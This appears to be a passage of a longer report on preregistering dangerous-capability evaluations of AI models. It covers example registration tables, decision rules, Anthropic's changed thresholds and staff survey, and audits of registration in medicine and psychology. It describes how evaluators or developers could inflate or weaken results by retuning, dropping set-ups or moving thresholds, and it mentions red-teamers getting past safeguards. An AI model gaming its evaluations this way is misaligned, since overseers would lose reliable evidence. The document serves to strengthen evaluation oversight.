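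The standard practice in machine learning is to tune a model on one set of data and test it once on another. Hofman and colleagues designed a two-part registration around this practice for researchers who train models to make predictions. Before training, the researchers register the question, the outcome, the data, the metric and the simpler models they will compare theirs with. After training but before opening the test data, they register the final model and any changes to the first part, and declare whether they have already seen the test data. Someone evaluating an AI system could similarly register the tasks, scoring and tuning rules first, then the final prompts and tools just before the real run.

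Six PhD students in machine learning tried the form and had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Five saw clear value in the form, and it did constrain their choices. One student registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average, later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan.

But the students found it hard to be specific. Several listed options they might try instead of committing to one, and the interviewers had to remind them to choose. When asked what they would do if the test score was disappointing, three of the six described going back to the test data. Two thought they should be able to keep updating the registration. A sample of six is too small to show how common these habits are, but evaluators may have them too. A simple precaution is to have someone outside the team hold the test questions until the team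 has registered its final set-up.

*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper on a system for generating personalised content, describes a small working example. The system's developers treated every case they had already looked at as diagnostic only. Before the formal test, they fixed the dataset, evaluator, scoring and stopping rules, and capped the number of changes they could make to the system. They kept all failed attempts. Once they had seen the formal dataset, they could not tune a later version on it and present the result as independent confirmation.

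### An example registration

The registration below is for an invented benchmark that tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. The evaluators tune on 100 questions and then run the real test on 200 others.

| Item | Fixed in the registration | What may change, and by what rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 300, split at random into 100 for tuning and 200 that an outsider holds | Two experts who haven't seen the model's answers may remove a faulty question; the report gives the score with and without it |
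| Model | The release candidate without its refusal training, identified by a hash of its weights | If the developer changes the weights later, the evaluators rerun every set-up and report both sets of scores |
| Pilot history | 14 prompts tried on two older models; best score 29% | Nothing |
| Set-ups | Six, with all prompts and tools in an appendix | Up to 10 revisions of each prompt, using only the tuning questions; the evaluators keep every revision |
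| Computing budget | 50,000 tokens per attempt | If more than 5% of tuning attempts hit the limit, it doubles once for all set-ups |
| Attempts | 10 per question in each set-up, or 12,000 in all | The evaluators repeat an attempt only after a technical fault, such as a server error |
| Refusals | Count as wrong | If any set-up refuses more than 2% of attempts, the evaluators can't report an all-clear |
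| Grader | One named model version with a written rubric | If it agrees with two experts on fewer than 90% of 200 tuning answers, experts grade one random attempt per question instead |
| Main result | The average score in each set-up, and the highest of the six averages | Nothing |
| Exploratory results | Scores by topic; share of questions solved at least once in 10 attempts | Anything else, with a label |

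The six set-ups might be a plain question; a prompt written by a biologist, with worked examples; the same prompt with longer reasoning; a version with web search; a version with web search and a second model checking the answers; and a version the evaluators have fine-tuned on similar problems. The last two are expensive, so there is good reason to commit to them before a release date gets close.

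The rules in the right-hand column matter as much as the middle column. If the plan allowed no changes, the evaluators would have to improvise the first time the token limit turned out to be too low. Each rule specifies a trigger that anyone can check and what happens next, and none lets the evaluators act on the score from the 200 questions.

Counting refusals as wrong would normally be a bad choice for this kind of test, since it makes a cautious model look incapable. The plan avoids this by testing a version without refusal training and by blocking an all-clear if refusals are still common. With 200 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points either way. Evaluators who need more precision should write more questions, because repeating the same ones helps much less. The plan would also need to state how each possible score would be interpreted, and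 someone would have to check afterwards that the evaluators had followed it.

### Registering several methods and reporting the highest score

Suppose the six set-ups score 24%, 31%, 33%, 36%, 41% and 45%. Without a registered plan, evaluators could report only the 24% and still describe that set-up accurately. Under the plan, they have to report 45% as the main result and the other five scores alongside it. The highest score is the main result because a dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do for a skilled user, and someone trying to misuse the model would also use whatever worked best.

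The highest score is slightly too high on average, because it is partly due to luck. If all six set-ups had a true score of 40% and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the highest score would average about 43%. This error is on the cautious side if the evaluation is meant to show that the model lacks the capability. If the developer wants to claim that the model has the capability, or that it beats an older model, the evaluators should run the winning set-up again on fresh questions. A fair comparison between two models also requires the same number of set-ups for each.

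Evaluators who report the highest score can also be allowed to add set-ups after seeing the results. A seventh set-up can raise the highest score or leave it unchanged but can't lower it, so it can't create a false all-clear. The report should still label late additions because they can create a false alarm, especially if the evaluators wrote the new prompt after studying the 200 questions. The more important rule is that nobody may drop a set-up, since that could lower the highest score.

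If six full runs cost too much, the evaluators can register a cheaper rule, such as trying all six set-ups on the tuning questions and doing full runs of only the best two. This would sometimes miss the best set-up, particularly when scores are close, but readers would at least know how the evaluators chose.

Someone studying how a model usually behaves would do better to report the average across set-ups, or the whole range, than the highest score. Vaccaro lists both options as things researchers can register. Registration doesn't require a hypothesis test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, registered several purely descriptive measures, including how often papers leave out details of the configuration.

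### Objections and replies

The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration works for ordinary experiments because they are expensive. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense no longer stops researchers from trying hundreds of versions. Reviews of existing research have the same problem, since anyone can reanalyse published studies for almost nothing. Medical researchers now widely support registering such reviews.

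Horton and colleagues have a point about experiments that a sceptic can rerun for a few dollars. But outsiders can't rerun tests of an unreleased model, and many safety tests aren't cheap. Even at a dollar an attempt, the example above would cost $12,000, not including experts' fees.

A second complaint is that any single registered set-up is arbitrary, which Vaccaro accepts as a limitation. The best response is to register a range of set-ups and a rule for combining them. The choice of range is still arbitrary, but this does less harm because readers can see the list and say what is missing.

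Shared code can omit abandoned runs, though machine learning researchers often say that sharing it is enough. Rubin's similar case for open data has the same gap. Vaccaro adds that relying on shared code leaves reviewers to test alternatives, when they have little time and would have to pay for the computing. The original team already knows what it tried and can write it down at almost no cost.

The objection that preregistration takes time is harder to dismiss. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said that registration made projects longer and more stressful, although they recommended it on the whole. Outside evaluators of AI models sometimes have less than a week. They can save part of that time by writing the plan before the model arrives, since almost everything in the table except the model's identity can be decided months earlier and reused, but tuning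 the prompts will still take days they may not have.

Safety researchers also worry about publishing dangerous details. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a public registry linked to a venue that would publish results regardless of outcome. This could save researchers from repeating each other's failures. But listing hazardous experiments would draw attention to them, and omitting them would leave visible gaps that a newcomer could fill in. Researchers might also feel bound to publish a dangerous result because they had registered the study. The post concludes that the registry probably isn't a very good idea and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead.

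These are good reasons not to put every plan in a public database, but weaker reasons not to register at all, because an evaluator can publish the scoring, the number of set-ups and the rules for changing them, and leave the questions and prompts with a trusted outsider. The post also argues that a failed attempt is almost no evidence unless the reader thinks the people who made it were competent, which applies to any all-clear. A list of set-ups helps readers judge that competence.

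### What evaluators say about registration

Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that give advice on AI evaluation and extracted 730 recommendations. Reporting and transparency came up in 44% of them. The reviewers conclude that people in the field see poor disclosure, more than poor practice, as the main weakness. Only 7 of the 730 were mainly about prompting and elicitation, so an evaluator relying on this literature would get little help with the choices that matter most in a dangerous-capability test.

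Their reporting framework allows for registration at two points. Evaluators would first register the design before building the test, including what it will measure, which kinds of task it will use, how much access to the model they will have, and how they will select or exclude tasks. They would register the analysis after building the test but before using it. Registering the design goes further than most registration in psychology, where researchers often take an existing questionnaire or task as given. It makes sense for AI because evaluators who build a test while watching a model's scores can make it easier or harder without noticing.

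The team turned the framework into a list of items for a Delphi study, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds and see a summary of each other's answers after each round. This appears to be the exercise run by Evals-Consensus, an initiative that includes one of the paper's authors. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the initiative as, in effect, a preregistered protocol, with participants from government, industry, universities and evaluation practice. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that it has published its first guidance and a statement of support signed by people and organisations around the world. The signatories endorsed shared evaluation practices in general, so their support doesn't show how highly the experts rated registration or whether they thought it was worth the effort.

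Support in principle for preregistration hasn't yet had much visible effect on published scores. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a preregistration, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The database draws mostly on leaderboards and other existing records, which may not collect such links. Some of the evaluations could therefore have been preregistered, but a reader who starts from the score would have no easy way to find the registration.

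## Stating in advance what each result would mean

The example registration in the previous section fixes the questions, the set-ups, the grader and the main result, but not what a score of 45% would mean. A developer could follow the plan exactly, get 45%, and then decide that the questions are easier than real laboratory work, or that troubleshooting was never an attacker's main obstacle. Either could be true, but the developer would probably have made much less effort to find reasons to doubt a score of 24%.

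This freedom weakens an all-clear in much the same way as picking the lowest of ten scores. The fixed test from the second section has a 10% rate of misses and a 5% rate of false alarms. If the developer explains away one alarm in three, whether or not the alarm is correct, it declares the model safe in 40% of cases where the model has the capability and about 97% of cases where it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of an all-clear falls from 9.5 to 2.4, and a reader who started with a 0.7 probability that the model lacks the capability ends at 0.85 instead of 0.96.

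A developer with good judgement would mostly explain away false alarms, which avoids needless delays. But this still weakens the all-clear unless the developer's judgement is almost perfect. Even if the developer recognised every false alarm, the ratio would drop below 9.5 if it also dismissed more than about 0.6% of correct alarms. So readers should discount an all-clear somewhat if the developer was free to overrule the test, even if they think well of the developer.

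### What the STREAM standard asks for

A decision rule removes this freedom, or at least lets outsiders see when a developer uses it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the reporting standard mentioned in the first section, gives the most detailed guidance on reporting such a rule. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and wrote 28 criteria for how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks. A developer can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, based on its reporting and not on the tests themselves.

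A developer earns half a point on the criterion about conclusions by stating what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For instance, if it concluded that a model was below a risk threshold, it describes the combination of results that would have put the model above. It earns the full point by also stating whether it registered this interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues worry that developers have an incentive to change their criteria after seeing the results. They still allow changes to a registered interpretation if the developer acknowledges them.

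Read literally, the standard lets a developer that admits it registered nothing still get the full point, and the reporting template has a "was not registered" option. That is reasonable for a standard about transparency, but it means full marks don't prove that a developer registered anything.

Under another criterion, developers state for each test which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a capability, and whether they chose those ranges before running the test. In the sample answer, a developer registers that a score below 60%, the average for people with at most a science degree, would be strong evidence that the model can't troubleshoot at an expert level. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that it can, and would lead to more testing, because a multiple-choice test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

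McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a rule for the overall conclusion. Before testing, a developer tells the British and American government institutes that it will move a model up to a tier called "Elevated Concern" if at least three of five conditions hold. The results below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Condition | Result | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model beats the average human expert on at least two benchmarks | Beats it on three | Yes |
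| Novices gain at least 30 percentage points from using the model | 27 points | No |
| Red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time | 46% | Yes |
| At least four scenarios in internal testing show a "major" increase in threat | Three | No |
| More than half of an expert panel think a safe release needs stronger safeguards | 6 of 10 | Yes |

Three conditions hold, so the developer has to raise the tier. Without the rule, it could have called the novice study the most realistic of the five and kept the model in the lower tier. If the panel had split 5 to 5, the rule would have left the model in the lower tier despite three near misses, which is a drawback of any rule with sharp cut-offs.

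The number of conditions required matters as much as the conditions themselves. If each one catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, independently of the others, requiring three of the five misses a dangerous model about 6% of the time. Requiring four misses 26%. A developer that could choose between three and four after seeing the results could therefore make a false all-clear more than four times as likely without touching a single test. (Real conditions would overlap, so the figures are only a guide.)

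Two of the conditions look weak. The developer's own staff presumably decide what counts as a "major" increase, so they have wide discretion over whether that condition is met. Red-teamers' success rate measures the safeguards rather than the capability, so a fairly harmless model could meet that condition. However, McCaslin and colleagues offer the list as an example of clear reporting, not as a recommended rule.

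None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues graded earned even half a point on the criterion about conclusions, though all three were published before the standard used to grade them. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for internal use. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how the benchmarks would combine into a higher or lower risk level.

Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, since nobody is sure how to interpret many of these tests. They suggest that developers publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk, without binding themselves to it. This would constrain developers much less than a decision rule, but readers could at least see when a developer had departed from its list and ask why.

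### How Anthropic has treated its thresholds

The best-documented examples of a developer changing its thresholds come from Anthropic, largely because it publishes so many of them. A developer that publishes none can change them without anyone noticing, so these examples aren't evidence that Anthropic behaves worse than its competitors.

Under the framework that Anthropic used until early 2026, more capable models needed safeguards from a higher AI Safety Level, or ASL. Most of the framework's tests were "rule-out" tests. If a model scored below a threshold, Anthropic concluded that it lacked the capability that would call for the next level. A score above the threshold didn't show that the model had the capability. Anthropic used harder "rule-in" tests, typically with human participants, to establish that. A model could therefore score too high to be ruled out but too low to be ruled in,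 and much of the judgement went into deciding what to do in such cases.

For the bioweapon-planning trial described in the first section, Anthropic had decided that a gain of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk and a gain of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% and the control group 25%, a gain of 2.53 times. This was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger and released the model in May 2025 with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic wasn't sure the model posed severe bioweapon risks but hadn't ruled it out.

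The statistics support that decision. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on each average. If those margins are standard deviations, a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from 1.8 to 3.6 times, and if they are standard errors or confidence limits, the interval is wider. Either way, the trial couldn't show that the gain was below 2.8 times. A rule requiring the whole interval to be below 2.8 would have led to the same safeguards without anyone having to judge what counts as close.

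Anthropic treated another threshold in the same system card less cautiously. For the Virology Capabilities Test, it set the threshold at 22.1%, the average score of human experts. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, beat that score but got only ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic considered the test saturated because even an earlier model had beaten the experts. That is a poor reason on its own, since both the earlier model and Sonnet 4 could have had the capability. The planning trial result was a better reason, because the gain with Sonnet 4 was only 1.70 times, although participants used an early version that was probably less capable. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how exactly Anthropic had reached its decision on Opus 4, which can't be determined from the thresholds alone.

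In February 2026, Anthropic reported changing a registered threshold for a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted up to 18 critical failures in each protocol, with fewer failures meaning that the model gave more help. Anthropic had registered an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but lowered the figure to 1.8 after further analysis and talks with experts. It thought 1.8 better reflected the obstacles people meet when they take a protocol into the laboratory, which is plausible because one critical failure can be enough to ruin a protocol.

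The group using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the model passed under either threshold. The change matters more for later models, since one that brought the average down to 3 would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. The group using the previous model, Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6, not far from the old threshold. In describing the trial, Anthropic doesn't date the change or explain the analysis behind it, so readers can't tell whether it came before or after the latest results. The trials also ran for different lengths of time (two days for Opus 4, four for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6), which makes any fixed number of failures harder to interpret.

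A registered rule can also be too vague to apply. For a trial of creative biology with 20 molecular biologists, Anthropic registered that it would need to see a significant difference between people with and without the model, and at least some participants "fully succeeding". Those with the model scored about twice as high, but experts didn't broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic's written summary doesn't specify whether the difference was statistically significant or what full success would have looked like. Anthropic probably applied the rule correctly, but an outsider couldn't have done so from the wording.

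### A staff survey in place of benchmarks

Anthropic's most disputed decision about Opus 4.6 concerned its threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. On one task, making code run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, exceeding the 300-fold threshold that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work.

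Anthropic then based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed better scaffolding and tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It argued that the benchmarks consist of short tasks, whereas the job requires people to manage week-long projects and understand the organisation's priorities. It also said that its case for ruling out this capability was more tenuous than for any earlier model.

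The decision had limited practical consequences. A model over the threshold would need ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. After Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a report to that standard for every more capable model, so that compliance wouldn't depend on such a difficult judgement. It published the Opus 4.6 report a few days after releasing the system card.

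In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought that releasing the model with ASL-3 safeguards was right but that the system for deciding had broken down, though every other developer's system is worse. Mowshowitz argued that if a model does very well on every test for some property, the developer should either presume that the model has the property or admit that it needed better tests.

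METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the survey when it reviewed a risk report that relied on the same answers. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 employees had at first chosen something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but didn't contact those whose answers implied less risk. One of the five never directly answered the question. The lowest available answer was "<50%", so the result would have looked the same if the other 15 employees had all thought there was a 40% chance.

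METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. But it agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and because the model had been public for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. So Anthropic's judgement was probably right, but the evidence in its report was too weak to show that.

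Asking staff is a reasonable way to assess something that no benchmark measures, and a developer can register a survey as easily as a benchmark. Before anyone answered, Anthropic could have specified the wording, which employees to ask, the rule for follow-up questions and how many employees would have to express concern to block a rule-out. METR's suggestions, which include more respondents, neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%, would fit easily into such a plan.

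The cases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 also show why a plan needs a default for unclear results. Both models did too well for the preset tests to rule out the next level easily. With Opus 4, Anthropic applied the next level's safeguards as a precaution. With Opus 4.6, it looked for other evidence and concluded that the model was below the threshold. Both decisions are defensible, but a reader who knew only the thresholds couldn't have predicted either.

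Anthropic has since come to rely even more on judgement. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of a later system card, describes a version of the company's framework, adopted in February 2026, that puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. In a later card, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below its threshold for helping to make novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The less a developer relies on thresholds, the more important it is to state what would change its mind, because readers have no threshold to compare the result with.

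### When a developer should change a threshold

Keeping a bad threshold can be worse than changing it. If a model turns out to have seen the answers in training, or a tenth of the questions turn out to be wrong, nobody should insist on the registered interpretation of the score. But it is hard to allow for such discoveries without also letting developers look for problems only when they dislike the result.

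*Declare and Justify* proposes that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that independent experts review them. One assumption is that the test tasks are a valid proxy for the dangerous one. For an all-clear to be valid, any model capable of the dangerous task must also succeed at the test. If a model failed the test but could still help someone make a weapon by another route, the assumption would be false, and earlier all-clears from the same test would be unreliable too.

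A test can also be too easy, so that models pass it without being dangerous. Anthropic makes this argument about short research tasks, and it is logically sound, because passing a rule-out test never showed that a model could do the job. But the argument only removes a reason to think the model has the capability, so the developer still needs new evidence that the model lacks it before giving an all-clear.

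A developer that wants to disregard a high score should therefore specify what is wrong with the test. If the questions are irrelevant or faulty, low scores were never reassuring either, and the developer should reconsider any decision that relied on those scores. If the questions are merely too easy, low scores are still reassuring. In both cases the developer should have evidence other than the unwelcome score, such as a review by experts who haven't seen the results, or a trial in which people using a high-scoring model still fail at the laboratory work. A change towards more caution, like the one for Opus 4, needs less justification if a mistaken release would do much more harm than a delay.

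A proper record of a changed threshold would give the old and new thresholds, the date, the reason, the evidence for it, which results the people involved had already seen, and the verdict under each threshold. Anthropic's note on the virology trial includes both thresholds, a reason, and a result that readers can compare with each. A developer could prove when it made the change by filing a copy of the record with a government institute that day.

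Developers can also plan for bad tests. The table below completes the registration from the previous section, assuming that novices with internet access average 30% on the same questions and experts average 50%.

| Top of the 95% interval for the main result | Conclusion | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 30% | The model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability | Releases it with ordinary safeguards |
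| 30% to 50% | Undetermined | Uses stricter safeguards until an uplift study is complete |
| Above 50% | The model may match experts | Uses stricter safeguards; only an uplift study with its own registered threshold can reverse this |
| Any score, if outside experts find faults in more than 10% of the questions | The test is invalid | Treats the result as undetermined and reviews earlier all-clears from the same questions |

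A score of 45% with a margin of 7 points has an upper limit of 52%, so the developer would have to use the stricter safeguards. It could still argue that troubleshooting isn't an attacker's main obstacle, but it would be arguing against its own published rule.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does something close to this. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff write and review a draft of the report, including the kinds of headline claims they expect to make, before they start work on the model. They leave the final prompts and settings out of this "preregistration" because they tune those once they have access to the model. They draft early mainly to leave enough time for quality checks. The drafts are internal, so outsiders can't use them to check whether AISI changed its interpretation. AISI also hopes eventually to define in advance which results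 would put a model above each capability threshold.

### Predicting the results

A decision rule specifies what a developer will do with a result, but not what result the developer expects. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan) proposes testing developers on their expectations too. An evaluation covers only a small part of what users will try, so a developer that relies on it has to understand how the model's behaviour carries over to new situations. A developer that can't predict how its model will do on further tests probably can't predict how the model will behave in the real world either.

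Chan, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, describes how a regulator might test a developer's predictions about its model. The developer submits the model with its evaluation results, and the regulator builds a second set of tests, perhaps with similar tasks but more varied inputs. The regulator describes these tests to the developer in detail but doesn't let the developer run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results. If the predictions are poor, the regulator could ask for more extensive testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer predicts better.

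Chan suggests that accuracy near 50% on yes-or-no questions would indicate poor understanding, but 50% is the right benchmark only if the model succeeds at about half the tasks. Suppose there are 40 tasks and the model succeeds at 8. Someone who predicts failure every time is right 80% of the time, so a developer who gets 34 predictions right, or 85%, has shown very little understanding. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with independent people who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, which avoids this problem.

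The direction of the errors matters as well. If the developer in this example was wrong about six tasks, the regulator should worry more about five unexpected successes by the model than about five unexpected failures. But if regulators punish only underestimates, developers will learn to predict success at everything. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind the predictions too, or penalising developers that consistently overestimate.

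Chan is unsure whether the exercise is worth the trouble. A regulator with a second set of tests could just run them and look at the scores. Everyone may also predict about equally badly, which would be useful to learn once but wouldn't help to tell a careful developer from a careless one. The proposal makes most sense for dangers that nobody can test directly, such as a real attack, where a developer's claim that the model is safe is itself a prediction.

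A developer could start with a version that takes much less work, by adding to its registration the score it expects on each test it already plans to run. If the model scores 45% when the developer expected 30%, the developer can't easily claim afterwards that it always knew the test was too easy.

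## Checking that the registration was followed

A registration restrains a developer only if someone compares the developer's report with it. Researchers in medicine and psychology have compared thousands of studies with their registrations and found that many don't match. Journals often missed the discrepancies because nobody involved in the review had opened the registration.

### What to compare, and in what order

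The first thing to check is whether the plan was filed before the results came in, because a later plan can't constrain the researchers. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 559 published trials. Only 4 were unregistered, but 92 were registered after the trial ended. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) recommend that researchers also report when they began collecting data, so that readers can compare that date with the registration date. If a registration has several versions, the relevant one is the last version filed before data collection began.

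The second check is whether the main outcome matches the registered one, including how and when the researchers measured it. Another 74 of the 559 trials had registered no main outcome or an unclear one. Of the remaining 389, 130 had changed a main outcome by the time they published, and about half of those had left out the registered one or not labelled it as the main outcome. That leaves 259 of the 559 trials, or 46%, that pass both checks. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 such comparisons, nearly all from medicine, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have a mismatch in a main outcome. Many of the comparisons didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so the estimate includes some harmless cases.

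A departure from the registration matters much less if the paper discloses it. In *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) planned to recruit researchers with no experience of registration until that group was at least 90% as large as the experienced group. They invited almost 2,000 people but stopped for lack of time and money, with 56 inexperienced researchers and 299 experienced ones. They reported this, and also that they had added confidence intervals their plan had ruled out. Readers can therefore see that the intervals do no harm and that the averages for the smaller group are less certain.

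Undisclosed departures are more of a problem, since only someone who reads the plan will find them. Claesen and colleagues compared 27 studies with their plans, all from papers with a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two studies kept to the plan and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that they didn't fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants. Klonsky's figure of 89% comes from this comparison. Some researchers explained that a reviewer had asked for the change, or that a detail, such as removing duplicate entries from one internet address, had seemed too obvious to write down. Claesen and colleagues didn't assess whether any departure changed a result, so their comparison doesn't show how many of the 24 studies involved p-hacking.

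For each departure, a reader should ask whether the researchers had seen the results when they made it, and whether the planned analysis would have given a different answer. Researchers can help by reporting both analyses. One team in the sample disclosed that it had excluded four people under a rule it hadn't registered, and reported that including them did not change the results.

Papers can also leave out parts of a plan. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 registrations with the resulting papers and found that 52% of the studies omitted a registered hypothesis and 57% added a new one. To find studies that were never reported, a reader has to search the registry for the team's other registrations. If a developer registered four tests for the same danger and its report covers three, the reader should ask what happened to the fourth.

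A vague plan is easy to miss because it passes every other check. Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was too loose to compare with the paper, so looser plans looked better. They had already excluded 7 of the 38 plans for lacking basic details such as a sample size, and 4 more because it wasn't clear which document was the final plan. A reader can check for vagueness by trying to think of an analysis that would break the plan. If a developer promises only to test hacking ability with appropriate elicitation, almost nothing it does could break the promise, so a reader learns very little from seeing it kept.

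### When nobody checks

In late 2015, a team based at Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, and wrote to the journal whenever a trial didn't match its plan. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines under which authors report every outcome they planned and declare any changes. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, found that 58 of the 67 trials broke the guidelines. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes, about five per trial, without declaring them.

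The count of 58 includes trials with any mismatch, however minor, and the team didn't judge whether the changes altered a trial's conclusions. But 13 of the trials, about one in five, didn't report a planned main outcome anywhere, which is harder to excuse.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, after an average of 150 days, and the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published theirs online.

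Some of the editors' reasons were weak. The team had counted any declared change as correct, so it had already allowed for *Annals*' objection that plans sometimes prove to be wrong and that specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". Trials in the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* had added about three or four undeclared outcomes each, although both journals said they lacked space for every planned one. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial to compare the documents, which the *New England Journal* said interested readers could do themselves. When the journal's own editors tried, they mistook a measurement due four weeks after treatment for one in the fourth week of treatment.

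*Annals* had a better argument, that registry entries can be vague or out of date and that a full protocol is more reliable. However, none of its five trials had a public protocol from before the trial began.

Peer reviewers may miss these changes because many don't check the register. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed 676 people who had reviewed a trial in the previous two years, and only 232 (34%) had checked the register for the trial they reviewed most recently. Most of the 232 said they mentioned any discrepancy in their review, and 46 had advised the editor not to accept the paper. Those who hadn't checked usually said that the manuscript gave no registration number, that they had no time, or that the register wasn't useful. Thirteen had assumed that the journal had already checked. People who answer a survey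 about registers probably care about them more than other reviewers do, so the true share may be below 34%.

*Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* covers 201 preregistered papers in the PLOS journals, which publish their reviews. An editor or reviewer reported opening the registration in 14% of cases and comparing it with the paper in 10%. Some may have checked without mentioning it, so the true rates could be higher.

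Just sending reviewers the registration details doesn't seem to solve the problem. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested this in a randomised trial with 13 leading medical journals, reported in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*. Papers were no more likely to match their registrations when reviewers received the details. The estimated effect was a 6-percentage-point drop in matching, with an interval from a 27-point drop to a 15-point gain, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Assigning the comparison to one person might work better. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* mentions a study that assigned a reviewer to do this, but that study tested only whether the arrangement was feasible.

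### Whether badges create false trust

If hardly anyone opens the registrations, readers who rely on a badge are trusting a comparison between paper and plan that probably nobody made. Klonsky predicts that badges will be distorted, applying Campbell's law that any indicator people use to make decisions will be distorted. This doesn't require outright fraud. Klonsky imagines a student who spots an interesting relationship in a dataset and tells a professor, who suggests writing the registration before they dig any further. The resulting paper would match its plan perfectly, even though the plan was written after the student saw the relationship.

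Klonsky also expects laboratories to keep publishing their successes and leaving their failures unpublished, so the usual false positives would still appear, now with preregistration badges. Some of Klonsky's colleagues already say that a finding can be trusted because the study was preregistered.

Defenders of registration can reply that even when a registration is flawed, others can see the flaws. Trial registries have gaps, but researchers can still use them to find and count late registrations and switched outcomes. Klonsky's 89% figure exists only because Claesen and colleagues could read the plans, and nobody could have seen that anything had changed in those 24 studies if they had never been registered.

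This reply works for switched outcomes if someone does the checking, but not for the student and the professor, whose registration hides the problem. In the experiments, psychologists gave registered studies little or no extra trust, so registration has probably created little false trust so far. The risk would be greater if badges had practical consequences, such as quicker approval for any developer that registers its tests. Journals and regulators could avoid much of the problem by giving credit only after someone has compared the report with the plan.

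### Detecting p-hacking from the published numbers

Statistical tests can raise a suspicion of p-hacking even when a paper matches its plan. *P-Hacking Preregistered Studies Can Be Detected* applies several such tests to a paper by Ongchoco, Walter-Terrill and Scholl, who ran seven preregistered experiments on whether walking through a virtual doorway weakens anchoring and got a significant result in all seven.

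An excess-significance test checks whether so many successful results are plausible given the studies' power. Francis, a critic, put the probability of a pattern this successful at about 1%.

The p-curve method uses the distribution of the significant p-values. If the effect is real and the studies have reasonable power, most of these values should be very small, often below 0.01. If there is no effect and the researchers selected their results, the values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. The seven values weren't clearly concentrated near zero, and the method estimated the studies' power at 13%, with an interval from 5% to 57%. Even with 57% power, all seven studies would produce significant results only about 2% of the time.

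A third method tests for insufficient variance. Chance alone should make the results of independent studies differ by a certain amount, and these seven were more alike than that (p = 0.002).

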